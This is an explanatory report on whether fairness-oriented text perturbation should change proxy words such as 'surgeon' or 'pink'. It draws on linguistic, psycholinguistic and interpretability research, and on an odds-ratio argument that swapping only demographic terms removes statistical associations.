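# Proxy words in fairness interventions: whether to change occupations, colours and other words that only suggest a demographic group

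## What is demographic perturbation, and what is a proxy word?

Demographic perturbation means rewriting a text to change the gender, race or age of a person in it while keeping the rest of the text the same. Researchers use it to measure or reduce social bias in language models, the programs behind tools such as chatbots and text classifiers. For example, *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) changes "women like shopping" to "men like shopping".

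Anyone who builds such a method must decide which words it may change. "Women" is an easy case because it means people of one gender. "Surgeon" and "pink" are harder. Neither word specifies a gender, but many people associate surgeons with men and pink with women, and a model that learns from what people write will tend to do the same. A word that suggests a group without meaning it is called a proxy word. Whether a method should change proxy words depends on its purpose.

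### Where the associations come from

A language model learns by predicting words. During training, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next (or, in some models, to each word that might fill a gap in the text), then adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word more probable. It is given no definitions and learns only from which words appear together, but those patterns carry a good deal of meaning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes computer models that represent a word purely by its co-occurrence statistics and that account well for data on human semantic memory. It also presents the view that people's implicit biases may arise in the same way, from automatically tracking which things occur together.

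If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the training text, a model that predicts well will make "she" more likely than "he" near "nurse". Nothing in the training procedure separates facts about the word from facts about who gets written about.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced the link between occupations and gender from a model's training data to its output. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI released its language model OLMo with the whole training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and looked for gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female terms than with male ones; "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. They then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter".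 The base model's output, before any further training, followed the corpus closely but under-represented women slightly more.

Direct co-occurrence doesn't explain everything. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) estimates that it linearly predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in two systems that link images with text, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Bias can also travel at one remove, from a demographic word to a word that often stands beside it, and from there to a third. (For race, the same analysis was inconclusive: the data held too few co-occurrences with non-white people.)

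One consequence is stereotyped output. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. A second model labelled the main character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories. The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Compared with artists, the odds ratio for a female character was 8.21 for secretaries, 7.40 for nurses and 0.006 for carpenters. Later training stages put more women into the stories overall, but the occupational pattern persisted, so raising the number of women in a model's output evidently doesn't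 by itself weaken the association between women and particular jobs.

The other consequence is unequal decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, and asked whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for distinctively White names than for distinctively Black ones, and favoured men over women by 1.92 points. Every model in the panel from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the pattern for gender was similar. A gap in either direction is an unequal decision, because the applications differed only in the name.

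### One perturbation, step by step

A demographic axis is a way of grouping people. Qian and colleagues use gender, race or ethnicity, and age. A demographic attribute is a value on an axis, such as "woman" on the gender axis or "senior" on the age axis. A demographic term is a word that their method treats as expressing an attribute and therefore changes, such as "she", "grandparent" or "Asian".

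In the earlier example, "women like shopping", the software first compares the sentence with a list of demographic terms and finds "women", which has the attribute "woman". It then draws a new attribute at random from the other two values on the gender axis, which in this scheme are "man" and "non-binary or underspecified". If it draws "man", it changes "women" to "men", along with any other words that refer to the same people, though this sentence has none. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so "like shopping" now describes men instead of women. When a text contains several demographic terms, the software lists every possible pair of a term and a new attribute, then draws one pair with equal probability.

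Rewriting is harder than this example suggests. Another sentence from the same work reads "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". If the person who bends over becomes a man, "she" must become "he" and the first "her" must become "his", but the last "her" refers to the friend and must stay. AugLy, a tool that works by fixed rules, produced "kiss him friends cheek", and another such tool, TextFlint, changed nothing. Qian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the perturber, on the Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset (PANDA), which contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten snippets from 524 crowdworkers. The perturber handled the sentence correctly.

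Word lists are still in use. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) swap words using a dictionary of male and female pairs. They checked the results by hand and judged 96% correct. In their example, "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer", "she" and "mother" become "he" and "father", while "software engineer" stays the same. In a newer variant, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) instructs a language model to pick the most natural replacement from a list, so that "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" rather than "oldmen researcher". This swap changes age instead of gender, and it also leaves the occupation unchanged.

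### Training with perturbed text, and testing with it

Trainers can use perturbed text to change what a model learns. If they add the rewritten copies and keep the originals, the technique is called counterfactual data augmentation, which Gupta and colleagues use. Their intuition is that a fair model should continue "She works as a" and "He works as a" in similar ways. If trainers replace the originals instead, the technique is substitution. Qian and colleagues do this, although they call their method augmentation. Their method produces one snippet for each original, so the dataset stays the same size and the resulting model can be compared fairly with an ordinary one. They trained one model, FairBERTa, on perturbed text from the start. They also perturbed the smaller datasets that adapt a finished model to a task such as judging the sentiment of a review, which they call "fairtuning". The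 resulting models were less biased on most of their measures.

More recent work applies the idea to reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a second model scores the language model's answers and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. When it should not, their training reduces the gap between the average scores of the two sets of answers.

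In testing, the model stays as it is. The tester feeds it the original and the perturbed text and checks whether the answers agree. The "fairscore" of Qian and colleagues is the simplest version of this. For a classifier *f*, a set of texts *X*, and a perturbed version *x′* of each text *x*, it is

fairscore = (number of texts in *X* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*)) / (number of texts in *X*),

so lower is better. The measure assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the group, and testers have to secure that case by case. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swaps the patient's gender and first name and holds the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies constant. It leaves out pregnancy, prostate complaints and the like, for which a swap would make no clinical sense.

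However, an answer can change for reasons other than the swapped demographic word. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question and left the gender alone, 14.1% of the answers changed. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to wording. The fairscore defined above includes no paraphrase baseline. With one in place, Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, which suggests that the test works with the right comparison.

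Proxy words matter in both testing and training, for different reasons. A tester wants to vary only the group. If the same edit turned "he" into "she" and "surgeon" into "nurse", nobody could tell which substitution had changed the answer. A trainer cares about what the model learns from the new sentence.

### The rule in PANDA

Qian and colleagues do not perturb words such as "surgeon" or "pink", which have "only statistical and/or stereotypical gender associations". They leave these words unchanged "precisely because our procedure aims to break statistical associations of this sort".

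The method leaves the words that carry the stereotype unchanged because breaking an association between two words requires changing one and keeping the other. Changing "he is a surgeon" to "she is a surgeon" gives the model an example with a woman in place of a man. If the occupation changes too, the result is "she is a nurse", which is just another example of the stereotype.

The rule has an exception for personal names. Qian and colleagues concede that names are only proxies too, but change them anyway because earlier studies had found that swapping them helps. So even in PANDA, meaning alone doesn't determine which words may change. The rule also depends on a goal, and researchers who have other goals, or who doubt that swapping the obvious words is enough, have chosen differently. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), the task is again to classify biographies by occupation.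 Scrubbing, which deletes demographic terms such as pronouns, left other words that still encoded gender, and the remedy there was to find and remove those proxy words too. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) focus on testing in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. They fault word lists for missing "subtle sensitive attribute references" and have a language model write the altered text, with freedom to change more than a list would allow.

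### The other meaning of "proxy"

Elsewhere in fairness research, a proxy is a stand-in that an analyst uses to estimate a person's demographic data, which are often unavailable. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expects creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race, religion or sex. Anyone checking whether a lender approves Black and White applicants at equal rates must first guess each applicant's race.

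The usual tool for the guess is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes a person's surname and neighbourhood and, as *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) explains, returns a probability for each of six racial and ethnic groups, from census data on both. To combine the two clues, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), the method assumes that surname and place are independent of each other among people of the same race. Bayes's rule then gives

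P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race).

Suppose there are only two demographic groups, and one makes up 20% of the population, 50% of people with a certain surname and 60% of people in a certain neighbourhood (the figures are invented). Someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has about an 86% probability of belonging to that group. This estimate is still a guess, and its errors carry over into any measure of bias that uses it.

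An analyst who uses BISG wants the tie between surname and race to be as strong as possible, because that improves the estimate. Someone who perturbs text to train a model wants to remove the tie between "surgeon" and men. The use of proxies in hiring experiments falls somewhere in between. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses first names "as a gender proxy", meaning that the experimenter puts a name on a résumé to signal a gender to the model.

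A single paper can involve more than one of these meanings. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) warns that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations may let a lending model treat groups differently even if it isn't given their race or sex, which is close to the worry about proxy words. The proposed test flags a feature if, among people with some value or range of values, the share who belong to a group reaches a threshold the lender chooses. To compute that share, the lender has to know who belongs to the group, and where no record exists, Sharma uses BISG estimates, which are based partly on surnames. The same audit can therefore test surname as a suspect feature and use surnames to estimate group membership.

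## What separates a word that names a group from one that only suggests it?

Qian and colleagues change "she" but not "surgeon", so anyone who follows their rule needs a way to tell the two kinds of word apart. Linguists have worked out such a distinction for gender, and most of the experiments that draw on it also concern gender.

### Lexical and social gender

A word has lexical gender if being male or female is part of its meaning. Gabriel and Gygax (2017), in *Gender and Linguistic Sexism*, give "queen" and "king" as examples. A word has social gender if people expect it to refer to a man or a woman, although its meaning allows either. For example, people may expect a nurse to be a woman, but the word only means someone who looks after the sick.

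Linguists usually list these two alongside grammatical and referential gender. Hellinger and Bußmann (2003) use the four categories to describe 30 languages in *Gender Across Languages*. Motschenbacher (2008), in *Structural linguistic gender categories and discursive materialization*, treats them as the main ways in which nouns for people construct gender, but the article aims to take apart the opposition of "female" and "male", so it doesn't present the categories as neutral facts. Grammatical gender, which German has and English lacks, sorts nouns into classes that control the form of other words. Referential gender is the gender of the particular person a speaker is talking about. It is easy to confuse with lexical gender because someone who says "my son" expresses both. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) separates them with the sentence "Every son loves his parents".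 The speaker has no particular son in mind, yet "son" still takes "his", so the gender must come from the word itself.

Spelling is a poor guide to lexical gender. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) points out that English words with gendered endings, such as "policeman" and "waitress", are exceptions, and that most words with lexical gender look no different from other words.

The labels vary between fields. Psychologists tend to write "definitional" and "stereotypical" gender, and some computer scientists write "factual" and "stereotypical". *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "(bio-)social gender" for a separate concept, the roles, traits and identities of people rather than what people expect from a word.

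### A test for contradiction

A word names a gender, rather than only suggesting it, if a sentence that gives the person the unexpected gender contradicts itself. "The king is a woman" is a contradiction unless the speaker is using "king" loosely or talking about a part in a play. "The surgeon is a woman" may surprise someone, but it describes a possible situation. This test also works for race and age, with a suitable change to the second half of the sentence.

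| Word | Test sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| king | The king is a woman. | Contradiction: the word has lexical gender |
| surgeon | The surgeon is a woman. | Consistent: a proxy word |
| nurse | The nurse is a man. | Consistent: a proxy word |
| pink | The person in pink is a man. | Consistent: a proxy word |
| grandparent | The grandparent is a child. The grandparent is forty. | Contradiction for "child", consistent for "forty" |
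| maid | The maid is a man. | No clear answer |

How often a word and a group appear together doesn't affect the result. OLMo 3 seldom wrote stories about female carpenters, but "the carpenter is a woman" still makes sense.

"Grandparent" rules out childhood but doesn't fix an age, since some people have grandchildren at forty. Qian and colleagues still treat it as an age term. Their practice is looser than the test used here, and the same is true of how they treat personal names, since "Mary is a man" is unusual but not a contradiction.

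Whether "maid" names a gender or only suggests one depends on the reader's definition. Someone who takes it to mean a female servant will find "the maid is a man" contradictory, while someone who takes it to mean a person who cleans hotel rooms won't. Reading the sentence more carefully doesn't help, because the two readers disagree about what the word means.

The two words in a gendered pair can also differ in how strongly they indicate gender. Many English speakers call a woman an actor, but few would call a man an actress. *On the Semantic Content of Grammatical Gender* reports a similar pattern in German, where people rated feminine job names for men as less correct than masculine job names for women. The parallel is loose because German has grammatical gender, but the finding is still a reason to test each word of a pair separately.

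The test covers only what words mean, not whether being a woman can be separated from everything society attaches to it.

### Do readers treat the two kinds differently?

The test relies on people's sense of what is contradictory, so it matters whether ordinary readers share it. *Beyond Gender Stereotypes in Language Comprehension* (2015) reports a similar test on such readers. Thirty-four native speakers of British English, recruited at the University of Sussex, each read 160 sentences in which a noun such as "king" or "engineer" came before "himself" or "herself". Half of the nouns had a gender by definition, and the other half were the 80 most strongly stereotyped nouns from an earlier rating study. After each sentence, the participants said whether it was acceptable in grammar and meaning.

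Readers evidently distinguish nouns that specify a gender from nouns that only suggest one. When the pronoun matched the noun, they accepted more than 92% of the sentences with either kind. Acceptance fell by about 75 percentage points, to 16.6%, when the pronoun clashed with a definition, as in "the king … herself". It fell by only about five points, to 89.3%, when the pronoun clashed with a stereotype, even though these were the most stereotyped nouns available.

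Kreiner, Sturt and Garrod (2008), in *Processing definitional and stereotypical gender in reference resolution*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with nouns such as "king" (gender by definition) or "minister" (gender by stereotype). When the noun came before a mismatched "himself" or "herself", readers slowed down by a similar amount for both kinds of noun. When the pronoun came first, as in the invented sentence "After preparing herself, the minister gave a speech", a mismatch slowed them down only for nouns like "king". Readers who already know that the person is a woman have no trouble with "minister", but "king" still contradicts what they have read.

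Kreiner and colleagues were addressing a dispute about whether stereotypical gender is stored with the word in a person's mental dictionary or inferred by the reader from knowledge of the world. Their result seems to fit inference a little better, although a stored default that context can cancel would produce the same pattern. *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading* supports inference more directly. Participants read a description of someone doing typically male or typically female work, followed by "he" or "she". For strongly stereotyped occupations such as blacksmith and beautician, a mismatched pronoun disrupted reading. A description of the work can thus be enough to create an expectation about gender, which suggests that no list of proxy words will cover every way a text hints at it.

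Researchers have also looked for the distinction in the brain, using electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes after each word. One such change, the P600, is a positive shift that starts roughly half a second after a word and often follows a grammatical error. Osterhout and colleagues ran the earliest study of this kind in 1997, according to *Beyond Gender Stereotypes in Language Comprehension*. They found a P600 both after "the queen prepared himself" and after stereotype clashes such as a nurse with "himself", though the response to stereotypes was smaller. They took the similarity to mean that stereotypical gender is part of the grammar.

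The 2015 experiment got a different result. Clashes with a definition again produced a P600, but clashes with a stereotype produced a positive shift at the back of the head and a negative one at the front left, which the experimenters interpret as the effort of finding a less likely referent. British raters think about 74% of nurses are women, so a reader who sees "himself" after "nurse" only has to think of a male nurse.

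However, participants who described themselves in more traditionally feminine terms on a questionnaire, such as "affectionate", tended to show a P600 for stereotype clashes too. Some readers may therefore process a male nurse much as they process an agreement error. The correlation comes from 31 people with usable recordings and several questionnaires, so it needs replication.

It would also be unwise to classify a word by the brain response it produces. *N400 or P600?*, a systematic review, proposes that the response to a stereotype clash depends on the task. It predicts a P600 when readers use the stereotype to work out who a sentence is about, and otherwise an N400, a negative shift that often follows an unexpected word. The direction of the clash may also matter, since Serafini and Pesciarelli (2026) describe evidence that men in stereotypically female roles tend to produce an N400 and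 women in stereotypically male roles a P600. The acceptability ratings are better evidence for the distinction because the gap between them is large and easy to interpret.

### How Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the vocabulary

Computer scientists faced the same sorting problem with an older technology, word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, or list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News. In that embedding, subtracting the vector for "woman" from that for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". The researchers wanted to remove the link between gender and programming but keep the one between gender and royalty.

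Their method first finds a gender direction *g*, the direction along which pairs such as "she" and "he" mainly differ. They estimated it from ten such pairs. For each word that should be neutral, they then replace its vector *w* with

*w′* = (*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*‖.

The subtraction removes the vector's component along the gender direction, and the division restores its length to 1. A further step places paired words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distances from every neutralised word, so that "babysit" is no closer to one than to the other. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender component, so the result depends on which words are classed as neutral.

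Bolukbasi and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which words name a gender. They began with 26,377 common words and phrases and picked out those whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contained a word such as "female", "man" or "sister". That left hundreds of candidates, which they sorted by hand. They rejected "mating", although its definition mentions a male and a female. They also rejected "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment, because people of every gender wear clothes of every type. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral. The final list had 218 gender-specific words.

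They then trained a classifier on this list and used it to sort the embedding's full vocabulary of three million entries. This brought the number of gender-specific words to 6,449, and they treated the rest as neutral. In tests against the hand-made list, the classifier reached 95% accuracy when both classes had equal weight. Its F-score, which measures how well it picks out the rare gender-specific words, was only 0.63 out of 1, so extending the list by machine evidently introduced a fair number of mistakes.

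The hand-made list includes "maid", "handyman" and "beard", even though Bolukbasi and colleagues mention bearded women as an exception. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally suit the application, which in their case was web search.

Crowdworkers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, suggested words that they considered male or female by definition or by stereotype, and rated occupations and analogies for stereotyping. They did not decide which words to neutralise, but the study used their ratings to check the outcome. Before the correction, at least half of the ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the embedding's top 150 analogies. Afterwards the figure was 6%, and scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

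If one guesses that a word is female whenever its vector in the embedding lies nearer to "she" than to "he", the guess is right for 92% of the words that the workers called gendered by definition and 89% of those they called stereotypical. On this measure, "waitress" and "sewing" look alike. But the classifier, which used the whole vector, could separate gender-specific from neutral words fairly well, so the embedding did contain the distinction, though not in the gender direction.

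### Do language models keep the two apart?

A language model such as Llama computes a new representation of a word in each context, over many layers, so there is no single finished vector for each word that an engineer could correct. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) asked whether such models use separate mechanisms for lexical and social gender. They take this distinction from Motschenbacher's *A discursive approach to structural gender linguistics* (2016), and call lexical gender "factual" and social gender "stereotypical".

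Their benchmark consists of short prompts whose next word reveals a gender. "The sister is nice, isn't" should lead to "she" because of what "sister" means, while "The nurse is nice, isn't" leads to "she" only by stereotype. Other prompts call for a gender word such as "female" instead of a pronoun. They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts and tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

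They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the model's network that can reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest is switched off. They estimated how much each connection contributes to the answer by comparing the original prompt with a version whose subject has the other gender. They then kept enough of the strongest connections to recover at least 80% of the model's performance. Even 100,000 connections, the upper end of the range they discuss, are less than 7% of the total.

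The circuits for factual and stereotypical gender overlapped heavily. Veloso and Schütze also used the circuit for one task to perform another. In Llama, the circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotyped noun, as in "The nurse identifies as", recovered the model's full performance when the subject was a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". Circuits for factual nouns worked well on stereotyped nouns too. Circuits for predicting gender words did somewhat better on other prompts that called for a gender word, where they recovered 77.2% of performance on average, than on prompts that called for a pronoun, where they recovered 72.9%.

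The word lists may exaggerate the overlap slightly. The stereotypical adjectives include "feminine" and "masculine", which are hardly stereotypes in the way "nurturing" is. The factual prompts include personal names, which would count as proxies under the contradiction test. The lists also differ from those of 2016, since "maid" is now a stereotypical word, while "maidservant" has gender by definition. None of this seems enough to explain such strong results.

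The other experiment was an ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Veloso and Schütze found the neurons that contributed most when a model predicted gender from a stereotyped word, and set their output to zero. Someone trying to remove bias this way would choose the same neurons. The table shows the percentage of probability that Llama assigned to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

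| Neurons removed | Stereotyped prompts: expected | opposite | neutral | Factual prompts: correct | opposite | neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

Removing 50 neurons cut the probability of the stereotyped answer by 20.6 points and the probability of the factually correct answer by 11.6 points. Before the removal, the model favoured the correct gender in every factual prompt. Afterwards, it favoured the opposite gender in 5.5% of them and the neutral word in another 4.9%. The damage to factual gender answers was also statistically significant in Olmo.

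The intervention reduced stereotyped answers more than correct ones, but it became less selective as it grew stronger. With ten neurons removed, the stereotyped answer lost about three times as many points as the correct one. With fifty removed, it lost less than twice as many. On stereotyped prompts, the probability of the opposite gender, such as "he" for a nurse, also fell, and the neutral word gained everything the gendered words lost. That may be welcome for "nurse", but not for "sister", because "sister" specifies a gender.

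In one control experiment, removing random neurons had no significant effect, so the damage doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. In another, removing only the neurons specific to stereotyped prompts had a weaker effect that didn't change the model's final answers. The neurons that contribute most to stereotypes seem to be largely the ones the model also uses for factual gender. Removing just five neurons from Olmo also made it more likely to propose verbs where a pronoun belonged, which suggests some harm to its grammar.

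A test that measures only stereotypes would miss all of this and record a success. On DiFair, a separate set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, the result was arguably worse than a mixed one. After the removal of ten neurons from Llama, the gap between male and female answers shrank by 5.3 points in sentences with real clues to a person's gender, where the model ought to be confident. In sentences without such clues it shrank by 0.6 points, which was not significant. (There were only 49 sentences with clues and 63 without.)

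These results come from two fairly small models, tested only in English and edited in only one way. Larger models may separate factual and stereotypical gender more clearly. Veloso and Schütze warn against relying on unfiltered neuron removal, and they mention other methods that try to remove the stereotype while preserving the factual signal. Still, anyone who edits a model directly has to remove the link between "nurse" and "she" without harming the one between "sister" and "she". The experiments indicate that this is hard when both links depend on many of the same parts of the model.

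Editing the training text avoids this problem because the words are sorted in the text itself, without anyone having to know which neurons link "nurse" to "she". Suppose the text contains "The sister packed her bag" and "The nurse packed her bag". Changing the person to a man gives "The brother packed his bag" and "The nurse packed his bag". "Sister" and "her" change together, so the model doesn't learn from the new text to connect "sister" with "his". "Nurse" stays the same and now appears with both pronouns.

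A model trained on such text might still use the same neurons for both kinds of gender, and Veloso and Schütze did not test such a model. Someone also has to sort the words correctly. If "maid" counts as a demographic term, the rewriter must find a male counterpart such as "manservant". If it counts as a proxy word, the rewriter keeps it and produces "The maid packed his bag". Either choice may be wrong, but the mistake affects only sentences containing that word, and a person can find it by reading the list.

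## Why does leaving proxy words unchanged break the association?

Changing "The nurse packed her bag" to "The nurse packed his bag" adds one male nurse to the training text. Whether such changes remove the link between nurses and women depends on how often "nurse" appears with male and female words across the whole corpus.

Suppose a corpus has 200 sentences, each about one person. In 80 of them "she" is a nurse, in 20 "she" is a surgeon, in 10 "he" is a nurse and in 90 "he" is a surgeon. The calculations and the proof below are original to this report. The odds that a "she" sentence is about a nurse are 80 to 20, or 4. For a "he" sentence they are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36.

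### Three ways to copy the corpus

Someone who wants to weaken this association could add one altered copy of every sentence, changing the pronoun, the occupation or both.

| Corpus | she, nurse | she, surgeon | he, nurse | he, surgeon | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 36 |
| With copies, pronoun swapped | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 | 1 |
| With copies, pronoun and occupation swapped | 170 | 30 | 30 | 170 | about 32 |
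| With copies, occupation swapped | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

If only the pronoun changes, the 80 sentences about female nurses produce 80 more about male nurses, and the 10 about male nurses produce 10 more about female nurses, so each group ends up with 90. Male and female surgeons likewise end up with 110 each, so the pronoun no longer predicts the occupation.

If both the pronoun and the occupation change, "she is a nurse" becomes "he is a surgeon", which is the other half of the same stereotype. Stereotyped sentences stay stereotyped and unstereotyped ones stay unstereotyped, so adding the changed copies doubles the size of the corpus but barely changes the odds ratio between gender and occupation.

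Swapping only the occupation also brings the odds ratio down to 1, so we can't rule it out from the counts alone. But it changes the work that the text describes. "The nurse emptied the bedpan" becomes "The surgeon emptied the bedpan", and the share of sentences about nurses rises from 45% to 50%, whereas swapping the pronoun leaves it at 45%. Real text also mentions hundreds of occupations, most of which have no obvious counterpart.

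Another drawback is that changing the occupation deals with only one association at a time. "She is a nurse and wears pink" becomes "She is a surgeon and wears pink", and "she" still appears with "pink". Changing "she" to "he" in the original sentence pairs "he" with both "nurse" and "pink".

### The general case

The same argument works for any attribute with two values. Call the values 0 and 1, let *a* be the attribute of the person in a sentence, and let *c* be the context, meaning everything else in the sentence, including any proxy words. Let *n*(*a*, *c*) be the number of sentences with attribute *a* and context *c*. The swap turns *a* into 1 − *a* and leaves *c* alone, so after one swapped copy of every sentence has joined the corpus, the new count is

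*n′*(*a*, *c*) = *n*(*a*, *c*) + *n*(1 − *a*, *c*).

Exchanging 0 and 1 only reverses the order of the two terms, so *n′*(0, *c*) = *n′*(1, *c*). In other words, each context now appears equally often with both attributes:

P′(*a* | *c*) = 1/2 for every *c*.

The attribute is therefore statistically independent of the context, and its odds ratio with any word or combination of words in the context is 1. Each context also appears exactly twice as often as before, so the mix of topics stays the same. If the attribute has more than two values, the trainer adds a copy for each of the other values, and the counts are again equal.

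The proof does not refer to specific proxy words such as "nurse" or "surgeon", so the trainer needs to list only demographic terms, not proxy words. The method therefore works even for proxies that nobody has thought of. This is probably the strongest argument for leaving proxy words unchanged, because a text can suggest gender in so many ways.

The proof requires a swap that leaves the context unchanged and restores the original text when applied twice. The swap that Demir and colleagues use to compare answers nearly meets these conditions. Its fixed rules turn "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" into the same advice for a male patient, and they also turn text about men into text about women. They change only the demographic words and their grammar.

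Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name "counterfactual data augmentation" in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They informally gave a similar condition, that each training example and its swapped copy should differ "*only* (or close to it)" in the targeted concept. A pair that differs in both gender and occupation fails this condition.

### How much of the text to replace

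Copying text lengthens training and also gives the corpus odd statistics. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that almost every word in a duplicated corpus occurs an even number of times, and that the vocabulary is too small for a text of that length. They therefore replace text instead of copying it. They alter each document as a whole, with a probability of 0.5, so that it stays coherent.

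If each sentence is replaced with probability *p*, the expected counts are

*n*ₚ(*a*, *c*) = (1 − *p*) *n*(*a*, *c*) + *p* *n*(1 − *a*, *c*).

For the example, these give the following odds ratios.

| Share of sentences replaced | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| A quarter | 4.4 |
| Half | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.23 |
| All | 1/36, or 0.028 |

With a probability of one half, the method amounts to tossing a coin for each person's gender, regardless of what the sentence is about. The balance is only approximate in a finite corpus. With 200 sentences, chance would usually leave the odds ratio between 0.57 and 1.75, and with 20,000, between 0.95 and 1.06. Tossing one coin per document widens these ranges, because all the sentences in a document change together.

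Replacing every sentence with its gender-swapped version reverses the stereotype, so the corpus now has 90 female surgeons and 20 male ones, and 80 male nurses and 10 female ones. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) found this problem while developing their method in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. When they trained a finished model further on swapped sentences alone, it sometimes learned the opposite link between gender and profession. For their main experiments, they trained models from scratch on both the original and the swapped sentences. They also duplicated the sentences without gendered words to keep the proportion of gendered text the same.

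*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a package of fairness tools that keeps the original texts by default but lets the user discard them. Discarding them from the example corpus would produce the reversed stereotype.

The choice of sentences also matters. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes two datasets built from the same Wikipedia sentences, each of which contains one gendered word and one stereotyped word. The researchers made one dataset entirely stereotyped by swapping the gendered word in every sentence that went against the stereotype, and the other entirely anti-stereotyped by swapping it in every sentence that fitted the stereotype. The datasets differ only in their gendered words. Swapping gendered words therefore balances a corpus only if the choice of sentences doesn't depend on the stereotype.

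Some researchers unbalance the data on purpose. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) chose professions for which a partly trained model showed gender bias and changed every stereotypical pronoun in the documents that mentioned them. In the example, this would leave only male nurses and female surgeons. They used the edited documents for a short stretch of training, after the model had already processed a good deal of ordinary text, and its bias fell. One-sided data can therefore correct an existing bias, although it would be a poor choice for training a model from scratch.

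Exceptions to the swap weaken it. Lu and colleagues don't change a gendered word that refers to a named person, because turning Queen Elizabeth into a king would make the text wrong. If this exempted half the sentences of each kind in the example, only a quarter of the enlarged corpus would be swapped sentences, and the odds ratio would be 4.4 instead of 1. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a man called Tom, "a successful and powerful executive". The sentence about him enters the corpus twice with "he" both times, which they say strengthens the association. But doubling every count wouldn't change an odds ratio, so on that measure the association grows only if the exemptions fall mainly on stereotyped sentences, and otherwise shrinks less than it should.

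### What the sampling step in PANDA does

Qian and colleagues replace their training text with altered versions instead of keeping both, so the share they replace matters. Their sampling procedure, Algorithm 1, never draws the attribute the person already has. This makes sense in a test, where an unchanged text would only be compared with itself, but in training it means a passage about one person always changes.

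With two gender attributes, the result would be the fully reversed corpus. PANDA has three, so half of the "she" sentences become "he" sentences and the other half refer to a non-binary or unspecified person, shown here as "they". The expected counts for the example are below.

| Pronoun | nurse | surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| she | 5 | 45 |
| he | 40 | 10 |
| they | 45 | 55 |

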